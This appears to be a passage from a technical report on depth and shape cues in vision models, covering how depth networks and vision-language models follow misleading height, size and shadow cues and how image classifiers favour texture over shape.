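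Changing the colours had little effect on MonoDepth's accuracy. Its average error was 12.4% of the true distance on the original images, 13.0% in greyscale and 12.8% with false colours. Removing texture by replacing every object with a flat patch in the average colour of its class raised the error much more, to 24.4%. With unrealistic flat colours the error was 19.2%, which suggests that contrast between neighbouring regions helps more than realistic colour.

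They then removed parts of a car to see when MonoDepth would stop detecting it. MonoDepth still detected the car without its interior, filling in the shape from the outline. Without the bottom edge, it detected only the sides, as two thin objects. It also detected invented shapes that resembled nothing on a road, and its estimates of their distance seemed to depend on where their lower edges were.

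In KITTI, cars almost always have a dark shadow under them. Van Dijk and de Croon therefore varied the brightness and thickness of a shape's bottom edge against 60 backgrounds. A black edge at least 13 pixels thick brought the average distance estimate to within 10% of the estimate for a realistic object. A white edge did not have this effect, although it contrasted with the road about as strongly. When they added a black shadow under the fridge and the dog, both appeared in the depth map, though the fridge was visible only up to the gap between its doors.

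### Is vertical position a shortcut?

MonoDepth's reliance on shadows to detect obstacles is a clear case of a shortcut. It works on ordinary KITTI images, but the network missed obstacles without shadows, which can still be dangerous.

Vertical position is harder to classify, because the formula is correct on flat ground. Every object in *CueClash* stands on the same plane, and Dan found that the lower object was closer in all 480 questions about which of two objects is closer. In some photographs the lower object is farther away, so the cue's validity depends on the scene. The cue is more likely to hold on roads, and *CHARM3R* treats flat ground as a reasonable assumption for most driving within some distance.

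Van Dijk and de Croon summarise evidence that people also use vertical position to judge distance. Epstein found in 1966 that perceived distance depends on both vertical position and background, and that lower objects look farther away against a ceiling-like background, the reverse of the usual effect. Using prism glasses that shifted people's view, Ooi, Wu and He found in 2001 that people judge distance by the angle below their eye level, meaning the height at which they expect the horizon. That resembles a network with a learned horizon. But people also use apparent size. It affected their answers when Sousa and colleagues asked them to judge the distances of cubes, even though they didn't know the cubes' true sizes and could also use the cubes' height in the visual field.

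In *GVDepth*, Koledić, Petrović and colleagues (2024) built a network that deliberately uses vertical position. It predicts where each point would meet the ground in the image, then converts this to a distance using the camera's known height and pitch. An ordinary network they trained on KITTI had an average error of 6.0% on KITTI and 16 to 46% on four other driving datasets with different cameras. The version using vertical position and known camera settings had errors of 5.7% on KITTI and 10 to 15% on the other four datasets. A version using apparent size, also adjusted for the camera, had errors of 11 to 19% on those four.

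This is good evidence that the weakness comes from the fixed camera rather than the position cue. A network that has learned *Y* = 1.65 m and *y*ₕ as constants will fail on any vehicle with a different camera. If the camera is 2.5 m above the road, a car at 20 m touches the ground 90 pixels below the horizon, and the network would estimate its distance as 13.2 m. The same assumption causes little error on KITTI's own test images.

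Giving size no weight is also hard to defend. Suppose that the heights of cars vary by 10%, and that the network's horizon is typically off by 4 pixels. Size then has an error of 10% at any distance, while position has an error of about 7% at 20 m and 20% at 60 m. Under the reliability rule, size should have 31% of the weight at 20 m and 80% at 60 m. Koledić and colleagues' full network combines the cues in this way, weighting each by the inverse of its estimated uncertainty. They found that position was more accurate near the camera and size at middle distances, though position was better again farther away. The uncertainty for position also rose sharply for a car whose point of contact with the ground, which the position formula requires, was hidden.

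### Later depth networks

Mortimer and Wünsche (2023), in *How Do Vision Transformers See Depth in Single Images?*, repeated the size, position and shadow tests on MonoDepth and on DPT, a transformer-based network. Changing size alone still had no effect on DPT's distance estimates. But DPT relied less than MonoDepth on the ground contact point, and it detected the fridge without a shadow. The improvement may not be due to the transformer, since DPT had trained on a larger mixture of datasets before its final training on KITTI.

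Depth Anything V2, a more recent network, can use size when vertical position doesn't contradict it. Liu and colleagues used its smallest version as a baseline for their single-cue images of five objects. The network gave the right order on 99.4% of images with vertical position as the only cue and 90.8% with relative size, where the odd object looked larger or smaller than the others. Without any cue, it scored 51.8%, about chance. It scored only 59.0% with familiar size, where the observer has to know, for example, that a pitcher is normally larger than a mug. The size cue on KITTI is partly a familiar-size cue, because the formula requires the real height of a car. These images don't set vertical position against size, so they don't show which cue this network would follow if the two conflicted.

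*DepthCues* (2024) tested 20 vision models, including Depth Anything V2, by training small classifiers on their internal features. Models whose features carried more information about human depth cues also tended to estimate depth better. This method needs more than black-box access, and a classifier can find information that the network itself doesn't use.

Current networks still depend on a level camera. In *Breaking the Horizontal Prior*, Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026) rotated images from five depth benchmarks. Depth Anything V2's average error was 9.6% on upright images, 10.9% on images rotated by up to 15 degrees, and 12.7% on images rotated by up to 90 degrees. The average error of Marigold, a network built on an image generator, rose from 13.0% on upright images to 20.0% with rotations of up to 90 degrees.

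Van Dijk and de Croon suggested that their networks behaved this way either because the training images varied too little or because the networks were convolutional. Tang and colleagues' results point to the training images, at least for roll. Depth Anything V2 uses a transformer and also has the problem, and in a sample of 20,000 photographs most were close to level. When Tang and colleagues trained a similar network in the ordinary way, its error rose from 10.0% to 13.5% with rolls of up to 90 degrees. Adding randomly rotated training images reduced the rise to 1.5 percentage points but slightly increased the error on upright images. Their own method reduced the rise to 0.7 points with almost no increase in error on upright images. It gives the network extra training tasks whose answers don't change when the image rotates, such as judging which of two objects is larger or whether one hides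 part of another.

*Evaluating Robustness of Monocular Depth Estimation with Procedural Scene Perturbations* (2025) reports that several recent networks, including Depth Pro and UniDepthV2, perform well under changes in lighting but poorly under changes in camera roll or focal length. The formulas for distance from size and from position both include *f*, so a wrong focal length affects both estimates.

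Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared depth networks in *SpatialArena* on public benchmarks and on their own recordings from a handheld rig. The rig's two side cameras look up and sideways, with a typical roll of 50 degrees. Across 37 models, the median error was 6.8% on the public benchmarks and 23.0% on the new recordings. Roll can't account for all of the increase. Façades, ceilings and sky fill much of the view in many side images, so they show little of the ground that the position cue depends on. Distances within a single image also vary far more than in the public benchmarks.

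## Misleading depth cues in vision-language models

When a vision-language model gets a cue-conflict item wrong, it may have followed the misleading cue, or the item may be hard for another reason, such as an object that is small or partly hidden, or two objects that are almost equally far away.

When a question has two options, very low accuracy rules out difficulty as the whole explanation, because difficulty alone can only push a model down to guessing, at 50%. Suppose a model follows the cue on a share *q* of the items where the cue misleads, and does at least as well as guessing on the rest. Its accuracy *b* on these items is then at least (1 − *q*)/2, so

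*q* ≥ 1 − 2*b*

A model that gets 30% of the cue-conflict items right must follow the cue, or something correlated with it, on at least 40% of them. If accuracy is 50% or higher, this bound is no use and the tester needs other evidence.

### Height in photographs and in a tunnel

In May 2026, Min and colleagues published models' scores on the two benchmarks they had sorted by whether the height cue gives the right answer. In EmbSpatial-Bench, it does for 80.9% of the depth questions. They tested three small open-weight models and then trained each on up to 2 million extra spatial examples. They also tested RoboRefer, which shares NVILA's base model but had more than 20 million training examples, and the much larger Qwen3-VL-235B. Each cell below gives the score on questions where height gives the right answer, then the score on questions where it misleads.

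| Model | EmbSpatial-Bench (%) | CV-Bench-3D (%) | SpatialTunnel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B | 63.5 / 34.9 | 93.1 / 75.4 | 0.57 / 0.49 |
| Molmo-7B, 2 million extra examples | 65.3 / 39.5 | 90.6 / 72.3 | 0.70 / 0.63 |
| NVILA-Lite-2B | 49.0 / 27.1 | 74.4 / 40.0 | 0.50 / 0.47 |
| NVILA-Lite-2B, 2 million extra examples | 60.7 / 41.1 | 97.2 / 93.8 | 0.88 / 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 54.7 / 32.6 | 75.5 / 55.4 | 0.78 / 0.36 |
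| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 2 million extra examples | 60.9 / 24.0 | 62.0 / 53.8 | 0.65 / 0.35 |
| RoboRefer-2B | 87.0 / 59.7 | 98.9 / 95.4 | 0.82 / 0.77 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 73.3 / 41.7 | 98.1 / 90.8 | 0.95 / 0.88 |

Every model did worse on the photographs where height in the image was a misleading depth cue, but the two groups of photographs may also differ in other ways. Min and colleagues therefore built SpatialTunnel, a rendered corridor whose floor, walls and ceiling are symmetric around the camera's line of sight. Two objects sit on the inner surface at fixed depths, and each can take any of 16 positions around the tunnel, giving 256 arrangements. The farther object appears higher in the image when both objects are on the floor and lower when both are on the ceiling. The score is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer when choosing between "Yes" and "No".

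Turning a tunnel image upside down swaps the cases where height in the image points to the correct answer with those where it points to the wrong one. Depths and sizes do not change, so the geometry is equally hard in both groups. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 0.78 when height was a correct cue and 0.36 when it was misleading, which is strong evidence that it relies on height. The other two base models had small gaps, which are uninformative because both models scored close to chance.

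More training data had mixed effects. It cut NVILA's gap on CV-Bench-3D from 34 points to 3, but widened Qwen2.5-VL's gap on EmbSpatial-Bench from 22 points to 37. Qwen2.5-VL's gap on CV-Bench-3D also shrank, but mainly because the model got worse on questions where height gives the right answer. In Min and colleagues' results on photographs, the gap was narrower after 2 million examples in four of the six comparisons, although they write that the bias intensifies as training data grows.

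### Misleading size and height

Zou and Marttinen published tests of eleven models in October 2026, with apparent size as a second misleading cue. Their rendered scenes show two simple shapes in a room with a chequerboard floor. A program sets each shape's depth, apparent size and position in the image separately, while the fog, lighting, floor and walls remain valid depth cues. Each condition has 500 scenes. The table shows the accuracies of five of the models. Its last column refers to an intervention on the network's internal values, which the next part explains.

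| Model | Both cues right | Size misleads | Height misleads | Height misleads, after write-back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 94.4% | 50.2% | 42.8% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.2% | 34.6% | 45.0% | 84.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 98.6% | 42.0% | 7.4% | 47.0% |
| InternVL3-38B | 98.4% | 39.0% | 24.2% | 32.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.6% | 32.6% | 46.8% | 57.0% |

Qwen3-VL-8B's fall from 94.4% to 42.8% overstates the influence of height, because the objects' relative size also changes between these conditions. In the first, the closer object is both lower and larger. In the second, it is higher, and the two objects look equally large. A model that judged only by size would fall from 100% to 50% without using height.

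The drop below 50% is better evidence than the drop down to it. With 500 scenes, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy of 42.8% has a margin of error of about 4 points either way, so height did mislead the model, but the lower bound on how often is only 14% of the scenes. For LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, with an accuracy of 7.4%, the lower bound is 85%. Zou and Marttinen also kept the depths fixed and lowered the farther object in steps, and the models became steadily more likely to pick it as the closer one.

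The effect was smaller in photographs, where Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell from 89.2% when both cues pointed to the correct answer to 75.0% when the height cue pointed to the wrong one. Greater difficulty alone could explain that drop, but Gemma-4-12B fell from 85.2% to 39.6%, which is below chance even allowing for the small sample of 144 photographs.

### Depth order inside the network

If those scenes were too hard for Qwen3-VL-8B to interpret, its internal values should contain little information about which object is closer. Zou and Marttinen tested this with a probe, a simple classifier that reads one fact from a network's internal values. A vision-language model represents each small patch of an image as a list of numbers, or vector. The researchers averaged the vectors for the patches that each object covers, giving *c*ₐ for object A and *c*ᵦ for object B. They then looked for a direction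 *v* such that the sign of

*z* = *v* · (*c*ₐ − *c*ᵦ)

indicates which object is closer. They trained the probe on scenes where neither size nor height predicted depth, so it couldn't succeed by learning one of those cues.

When height was a misleading depth cue, the probe recovered the correct depth order from Qwen3-VL-8B on 99.0% of the scenes, while the model answered 42.8% correctly. Replacing the image with plain grey cut the probe's accuracy to 63%, so the probe depended mainly on the image's content. These results make it unlikely that the scenes were too hard for the model to interpret. The evidence is weaker for photographs, where the probe was right on 82.6% of the items and the model on 75.0%.

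To test whether the network can use this information, Zou and Marttinen also changed its internal values. Their "write-back" method adds a multiple of *v* to the patches of the object that the probe classifies as closer and subtracts it from the other object's patches. This changes a positive *z* to *z* + 2*αm* and a negative *z* to *z* − 2*αm*, where *m* is the average length of the network's vectors and *α* is the chosen strength. The method does not use the correct answer for the scene.

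Write-back raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 42.8% to 71.4% when height was misleading and from 50.2% to 90.8% when size was. Using random directions instead of *v* left accuracy at 41.5% when height was misleading, so the improvement didn't come from merely disturbing the network. Asking the model to reason without relying on size or height lowered accuracy to 36.0%. But write-back did little for some models, and it made both Gemma models less accurate on photographs. Where it works, it is good evidence that the network contained usable depth information that had too little effect on its answers.

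Min and colleagues looked for a connection between height and depth inside the network in another way. They swapped the two objects in a question, for example from "Is A above B?" to "Is B above A?", and recorded how the internal values shifted. With the average shift for each relation, they calculated

index = ¼ [cos(above, far) + cos(below, close) − cos(above, close) − cos(below, far)]

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two shifts. A positive index means that the network represents "above" and "far" in similar ways. It was 0.54 for NVILA and 0.36 for RoboRefer, which also did much better where height misled. The index is only a rough guide, though. For Qwen2.5-VL it barely changed with extra training, from 0.46 to 0.47, while the gap on EmbSpatial-Bench grew by 15 points.

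A model could get an object's height in the image from the position code, which marks the row and column of each patch. In *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) mirrored the column codes in the part of the model that processes the image, without changing any pixels. In three models, this produced the same answer as flipping the image on 84 to 93% of left-right questions. Because the questions had only two options, any disturbance that changed the answer would also produce the flipped-image answer, so they also tried random rearrangements of the columns. Rearrangements that reversed the order of the two objects changed answers more often than those that kept it, by 19 to 31 percentage points, but both kinds changed many answers.

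Qwen2.5-VL-7B's use of height as a depth cue depended on intact row codes, but random rearrangements of the rows also pushed its answers away from the cue, which leaves the result unclear. The effect was weaker in a smaller model and did not appear on EmbSpatial-Bench.

### CueClash

Dan's benchmark, *CueClash*, dates from November 2026 and extends the test from depth order to four other relations. Its rendered scenes show four to eight cubes, spheres, cylinders and cones on flat ground, with 600 statements at each of three difficulty levels. These are the picture cues and the shortcut gaps at medium difficulty, in percentage points:

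| Relation | Picture cue | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is closer than B | A covers more pixels | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A is taller than B | A is taller in pixels | +3 | +17 | +17 |
| A touches B | their outlines are within 3 pixels | +27 | +50 | +18 |
| C is between A and B | C is near the line from A to B in the picture | +45 | +43 | +43 |
| A fits between B and C | the gap is at least as wide as A in pixels | +32 | +65 | +45 |
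| All five | | +21 | +35 | +25 |

The overall gaps range from +18 to +37 points across the three levels. The figures for single relations have margins of error of about 15 points. "Closer" is a control. Height always gives the right answer to these questions, so Dan had to use size as the cue. The zero gap shows that these models don't judge depth by apparent size in such scenes, but it doesn't show whether they use height.

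Dan also tested six other models. Five scored below 70% even with exact coordinates, which means they could not reason reliably about the relations, so Dan does not interpret their gaps. The sixth, Grok 4.7, had a gap of +33 points at medium difficulty.

Dan collected the answers in October 2026, and several of the models are no longer current. By December, the strongest public models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, so the latest systems may not show the same gaps. The main small models in the tunnel experiment are even older, and Qwen3-VL has since replaced Qwen2.5-VL.

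### The cube and the gap

Comparing pixel widths gives the wrong answer for the pink cube item described at the start of the report, because the cube and the gap appear at different scales. The cube is 1.12 units wide and spans 132 pixels, or 118 pixels per unit. The gap is 1.85 units wide and spans 60 pixels, or 32 pixels per unit. At the gap's scale, the cube would span 1.12 × 32 = 36 pixels and fit easily.

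The scales differ because the gap is farther from the camera and also runs at a slant to the line of sight, which makes it look narrower than it would from the front. When Dan asked Claude Opus 5.5 to reason step by step about a pink cube, a purple cylinder and an orange sphere, it tried to correct for distance. It estimated that the cube would shrink to about 100 pixels if moved back, compared this with a gap of 60 to 70 pixels, and wrongly concluded that the cube would not fit.

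Dan compared the models with a simple program that corrects widths for distance but not for slant. Some objects are too wide for the gap but look narrow enough to fit because they stand farther away than the gap. Correcting for distance is enough to solve these items, and the program got 93% of them right at medium difficulty. Opus 5.5 got 83%, GPT-5.5 47% and Gemini 43%. Items like the pink cube, where the object fits but looks too wide, usually require a correction for slant as well. The program got 3% of these right, compared with 53% for Opus 5.5, 20% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Gemini.

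These results come from runs at low reasoning effort. With high effort and a budget of 16,384 tokens, the gap on "fits" items fell from +32 to +10 points for Opus 5.5, from +65 to +43 for GPT-5.5 and from +45 to +30 for Gemini, though Gemini's change could be due to chance. GPT-5.5's accuracy on the misleading half rose from 33% to 57%. The overall gaps fell less, by 5 to 10 points.

### Are the misleading items simply harder?

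At low effort, GPT-5.5 scored 33% on the misleading "fits" items, which is good evidence that it follows the picture. By the bound above, it must do so on at least a third of these items. Opus 5.5 and Gemini scored 68% and 50% on the same items, so the bound does not show whether they follow the picture.

Dan therefore used a regression to estimate how large the gap would be if the two halves were equally difficult. The regression adjusts for how close each item is to the dividing line between true and false, how much of each object is hidden, how small the objects look, how many there are, the camera angle and how the program built the scene. The adjusted "fits" gaps are +24 points for Opus 5.5, +56 for GPT-5.5 and +29 for Gemini. The gap could plausibly be zero for Opus 5.5 and Gemini on the easy items, but not for any of the three models at medium or hard difficulty.

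A regression can adjust only for the kinds of difficulty that were measured. The overall gap was also much larger on close calls than on clear cases. It was +33 to +42 points in the third of items nearest the dividing line and 0 to +9 points in the third farthest from it. An observer that averages the picture cue with the true geometry would show this pattern, but so would one that judges only the geometry and makes random errors.

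Another control changed the input but kept the statement the same. Dan gave the models a to-scale overhead map of the scene along with the picture, and the overall gaps fell to +4.0, +5.3 and +4.7 points. When the models got exact coordinates and definitions instead of the picture, they were 99 to 100% correct and the gaps nearly disappeared. The misleading items are therefore not harder to reason about once the layout is known. But the map also removes the need to recover the layout from the picture, which could still be harder for those items.

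To narrow this down, Dan gave the models text with pixel measurements of the picture, with or without each object's distance from the camera. To check whether the text contained enough information, a solver program read it and applied the definition of the relation. For "fits", the solver was right on 65% of items with the pixel measurements alone and 97% with the distances as well. When the models received both, along with the picture, their "fits" gaps fell to +10, +17 and +20 points. The models therefore fail mostly at extracting sizes and distances from the picture, and less at the calculation that follows.

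The most direct test of the difficulty explanation uses a second camera. Moving the camera changes which statements the picture cue is right about, but not the scene or the correct answers. Dan used 465 statements whose truth does not depend on the viewpoint. GPT-5.5's gaps were:

| Picture shown | Gap by the first camera's cue | Gap by the second camera's cue |
|---|---|---|
| First camera | +44.0 | +2.5 |
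| Second camera | +11.8 | +30.3 |

Most of the errors moved with the cue, whereas they should have stayed with the same scenes if those scenes were simply hard. Measured by the second picture's own cue, the gaps in that picture were only +3.1 for Opus 5.5 and +8.9 for Gemini, and both could be zero. The cue was wrong on only 68 of the statements in that picture, so this test can miss a moderate effect. The evidence that the models follow the picture is therefore strong for GPT-5.5, but for Opus 5.5 and Gemini it depends more on the regression and the changed inputs.

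### Two confounded relations

Dan treats "between" and "touching" as confounded because their misleading items share another property that could make them hard. An object counts as "between" two others if it is within 10 degrees of the line joining them, and as not between them if it is at least 30 degrees off. In all 30 false statements where the cue points to the wrong answer, the object is 30 to 60 degrees off the line, compared with 4 of the 30 where the cue points to the right answer. Because a misleading cue and closeness to the cutoff almost always coincide, a regression cannot separate their effects.

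The models also use a looser definition of "between" than Dan does. Given exact coordinates but no definition, they still had gaps of +28, +23 and +10 points. Adding the numerical definition reduced all three to zero, so part of the original gap comes from this difference in definition.

In every true case of "touching" that the cue gets wrong, a third object hides the point of contact. Opus 5.5 recognised only 10% of these contacts from the picture, and Dan leaves open whether anyone could do so reliably. Such a score may depend little on vision. When Dan explained in the prompt that the test left out near misses, Opus 5.5's accuracy on hidden contacts rose to 83%, because it could infer that objects that looked close must be touching.

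Without these two relations, the average gaps across the three difficulty levels are +7 to +12 points for Opus 5.5, +27 to +29 for GPT-5.5 and +17 to +22 for Gemini. Nearly all of the remaining gap for Opus 5.5 comes from "fits".

### Comparison with people

People also correct only partly for perspective. Size constancy is the tendency to see an object as the same size at different distances. To compare the models with people, Dan asked each model to work out a map of the scene from above, giving every object's position on the ground. A map that copied positions straight from the picture would squash depth relative to width. If *c* is the depth-to-width ratio of such a copy and *m* is the ratio in the model's map, both relative to the true layout, the constancy index is

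ln(*m*/*c*) / ln(1/*c*)

The score is 0 for a copy of the picture and 1 for an undistorted map. At medium difficulty, the typical copy keeps 0.61 of the true ratio and Opus 5.5's typical map keeps 0.83. Opus 5.5's score is therefore ln(0.83/0.61)/ln(1/0.61), or about 0.62, close to the median of 0.60 that Dan reports across all scenes. GPT-5.5 scored −0.01 and Gemini scored 0.07.

Dan estimates that people score about 0.5, based on a figure in a 1999 study of how people judge the shapes of objects on real ground. This makes Opus 5.5 look roughly human, but nobody has tested people on the *CueClash* pictures, which may be harder to judge than real scenes. The comparison still suggests that a person who corrected only halfway for perspective would also have a positive shortcut gap. The maps are also a poor guide to individual answers, because on the misleading "fits" items, whether a model's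 map gave the right answer had little to do with whether the model did.

### Photographs again

Dan also tested the three models on photographs from CV-Bench, using the lower edge of each object's box as the height cue. The models answered 95 to 98% of the 600 depth questions correctly, so their overall accuracy would give little reason for concern. The lower object was the farther one in only 88 of the photographs, but these account for 9 of Opus 5.5's 11 errors, 18 of GPT-5.5's 30 and 20 of Gemini's 26. Accuracy was 10, 18 and 22 points lower, respectively, on these photographs than on those where the lower object was nearer.

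The same benchmark asks which of two objects is closer to a third. In 80% of cases, the object that looks closer in the photograph really is closer. In the other 20%, GPT-5.5 still chose the object that looked closer 48% of the time. Its answers correlated more strongly with apparent closeness (0.79, the model's "cue utilization" in Brunswik's terms) than the correct answers did (0.60, the cue's "ecological validity").

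Dan did not adjust these results for difficulty and treats the gaps as an upper limit on the cues' influence. Results on a small set of rendered scenes are a reason for particular caution about height. Some objects in these scenes stand on pedestals, so that the lower object is farther away in 16 depth questions. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 answered all 16 correctly, and Gemini answered 15 correctly. The errors on photographs may therefore come from scenes where it is hard to see what the objects are standing on.

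## Texture against shape in image classifiers

Shape and texture hardly ever indicate different objects in ordinary photographs, because something with the outline of a cat normally also has the fur of a cat. Researchers therefore had to create images in which the two conflict to find out which one an image classifier uses. Conflicts involving depth are easier to find, because height in the image is a misleading depth cue in a fair number of ordinary photographs.

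The classifiers were convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. A common view was that these networks recognize objects by shape, combining edges into parts, such as wheels, and parts into whole objects. Some evidence pointed to texture, since networks could still classify images after researchers had scrambled the overall shape, and they did badly on sketches. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) tested shape against texture in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* and compared the networks with people. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* describes a simpler test from about the same time, in which the texture of one object filled the silhouette of another.

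### Objects without texture

Geirhos and colleagues began with 160 photographs of single objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, elephant, bottle and truck. They also made greyscale versions, black silhouettes and line drawings of the edges. A further 48 images showed only texture, such as a close-up of elephant skin or many bottles side by side. They kept only photographs and textures that all four of their networks (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50) classified correctly, so that each cue was known to be enough on its own for a correct classification.

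People and networks recognised nearly all the objects in colour and greyscale images. The networks did much worse than people on silhouettes, and the gap was larger on line drawings. These are suppression tests, so the networks may have failed because they relied on the missing texture. They may also have failed because the images were unfamiliar, since a network trained on photographs has never had a line drawing as input. The researchers therefore wanted images that kept the general look of photographs and contained both texture and shape cues.

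### The conflict images

The cue-conflict images come from style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one picture in the texture of another. The set has 1,280 images, five for each combination of 16 shapes and 16 textures. In 80 of them the shape and texture come from the same category, which leaves 1,200 with conflicting cues. For an image of a cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, and its next two predictions were a lemur and a black swan.

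On each trial, a participant saw a small square for 300 milliseconds, the image for 200, and then a pattern of random noise for 200. The noise, called a mask, limits feedback between stages of the visual system. The four networks have no such feedback, so the mask makes the comparison fairer. The participant then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Participants were told to choose the category they saw and that there was "no right or wrong answer". The instructions did not mention shape or texture.

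The nine experiments had 97 participants and 48,560 trials in total. Only ten people took part in the main conflict experiment, but each judged all 1,280 images.

### Shape bias

Let *S* be the number of answers that match the shape category and *T* the number that match the texture category. Then

shape bias = *S* / (*S* + *T*)

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The networks usually classified a cat with elephant skin as an elephant, and their shape biases were 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

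The formula leaves out the many answers that matched neither category. Geirhos and colleagues note that a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard for both people and networks. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith trained a ResNet-50 for *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020). It chose the shape category for 11.7% of the images, the texture category for 48.4%, and another category for the remaining 39.9%. Its shape bias is therefore 11.7/(11.7 + 48.4), or 19.5%. Critics have since questioned both the shape-bias score and the images. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) points out that the texture can bring some of its own object's shape into the image.

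Two checks by Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the result holds beyond the original set-up. A network trained on Open Images, a different collection of photographs, had a similar texture bias. And 32 other people who were shown silhouettes filled with a texture still judged them mostly by shape. But the networks favoured texture less strongly on these images, so the size of their bias depends on how the experimenter combines the cues.

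The human preference may not extend to other primates. Zaidi and Kar (2024), in *Revisiting shape versus texture bias in primate vision*, trained two macaques to choose between two objects and then showed them the style-transfer images. The monkeys were right on 80 to 89% of trials without a conflict, but on only 14% when an elephant shape had the texture of a chair. If the other option was always a chair, the bound used for the depth questions implies that they followed texture on at least 72% of those trials. Results varied between pairings, and two animals are a small sample. *Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex* reports that neural responses in the inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects, grouped images by texture more than by shape. These recordings don't show what a monkey would choose.

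### Stylized-ImageNet

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that the networks preferred texture because texture was enough to do well on ImageNet. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, far too small to contain an object's outline, had the right category among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

To make texture useless, they therefore repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a random painting from a set of 79,434. In the resulting collection, Stylized-ImageNet, a lemur keeps its outline, but its fur may turn into brushstrokes. When the researchers trained and tested the small-patch network on these images, it scored only 10.0%, while ResNet-50 still reached 79.0%. This is good evidence that the repainting removed most of the useful local texture.

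Training on Stylized-ImageNet raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. The researchers made the training images and the conflict images with different style-transfer algorithms, so the network could not have succeeded by adapting to one algorithm's quirks. Since the network's design was unchanged, they concluded that the texture bias comes from the training data. They suggest that texture may be a "shortcut" on ImageNet. Calling it a shortcut assumes that the task is to recognise objects as people do.

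They also compared four ways of training ResNet-50. The detection score measures how well a system built on the network finds objects in photographs from another dataset, Pascal VOC. The corruption error covers 15 kinds of image damage, such as noise, blur and snow, and lower is better.

| Training images | ImageNet accuracy | Detection score | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 70.7 | 76.7 |
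| Stylized-ImageNet | 60.2% | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| Both | 74.6% | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| Both, then ImageNet again | 76.7% | 75.1 | 73.8 |

Geirhos and colleagues attribute the improvements to a shape-based representation. In a separate set of distortions, the network trained only on Stylized-ImageNet did better than the ordinary one on everything except blur, and came close to human accuracy. But in the table, the same network, which had a shape bias of 81%, had a slightly higher corruption error than the ordinary one. The large improvement came from training on both sets, and more varied training images could explain it even if shape played no role.

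Later results also show that networks with a higher shape bias are not always more robust. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested networks trained to resist adversarial examples, which are images with small changes designed to fool a classifier. Networks trained more strongly in this way had a higher shape bias but coped worse with random distortions. Rotating the images by 90 degrees halved these networks' accuracy.

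### Why networks learn texture

Hermann and colleagues tested whether networks rely on texture more than shape because shape is harder to learn. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on large letters made up of small copies of a different letter. The networks learned to identify the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones.

Hermann and colleagues next looked at data augmentation, the random changes that developers make to training images so that a network doesn't memorise them. In the standard method, the network trains on a random crop covering 8% to 100% of the photograph. A small crop of a cat may contain plenty of fur and no outline. When they always cropped the centre instead, shape bias rose by 5 to 9 percentage points in four networks, though accuracy on ImageNet fell.

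They then added other changes to ResNet-50's training one at a time. Each row below includes all the changes above it.

| Training | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Distorted colours | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 17.2% | 38.8% | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| Noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
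| Crops of at least 64% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Changes to more of the images | 33.3% | 27.1% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| Three times as much training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The first two changes do not reduce accuracy. In the last rows, accuracy falls by about five points, but the network goes by shape most of the time. None of these changes required paintings. People see objects in poor light, at a distance and out of focus, and Hermann and colleagues suggest that this variety is part of what ImageNet lacks.

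The training objective mattered less. SimCLR, which learns without labels by matching altered copies of the same image, gave a shape bias of 37.0%, compared with 21.9% for ordinary training with labels. But ordinary training with SimCLR's augmentations gave 40.4%, so the augmentations explain the difference. A network trained to tell how far an image had been rotated scored 32.3%, which suggests that the objective has some effect.

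Even the texture-biased networks contained a good deal of information about shape. A probe of the last convolutional layer identified the shape category of 77.9% of the conflict images for AlexNet and 66.2% for ResNet-50, compared with about 6% for guessing. Less shape information was available in later layers. A network's answers are therefore a poor measure of how much shape information it contains.

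If the training data cause the preference for texture, it should depend on how reliably texture predicts the object during training. Park and colleagues tested this by laying textures over photographs and varying the share of training images in which the texture matched the object. They call this share "cue precision", which corresponds to cue validity. At 10%, which is chance with ten categories, classifiers trained on the fixed features of existing networks chose the texture's category for 4.9% of the conflict images. At 75% they chose it for 29.3%, and at 100% for 85.5%. The effect was stronger in two networks trained entirely from scratch, which chose the texture's category for 74.7% of the conflict images at 75% cue precision.

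The benefit of unreliable texture early in training didn't last, although the title of their paper emphasises that stage. Networks that had started at 10% chose texture for 6.8% of the conflict images. After one more pass through data in which texture was highly reliable, they chose it for 82.7%, and after 48 passes they chose it for every image. Park and colleagues accept that texture has to stay unreliable throughout training. The textures were artificial and the networks small, so large models may not change at the same speed.

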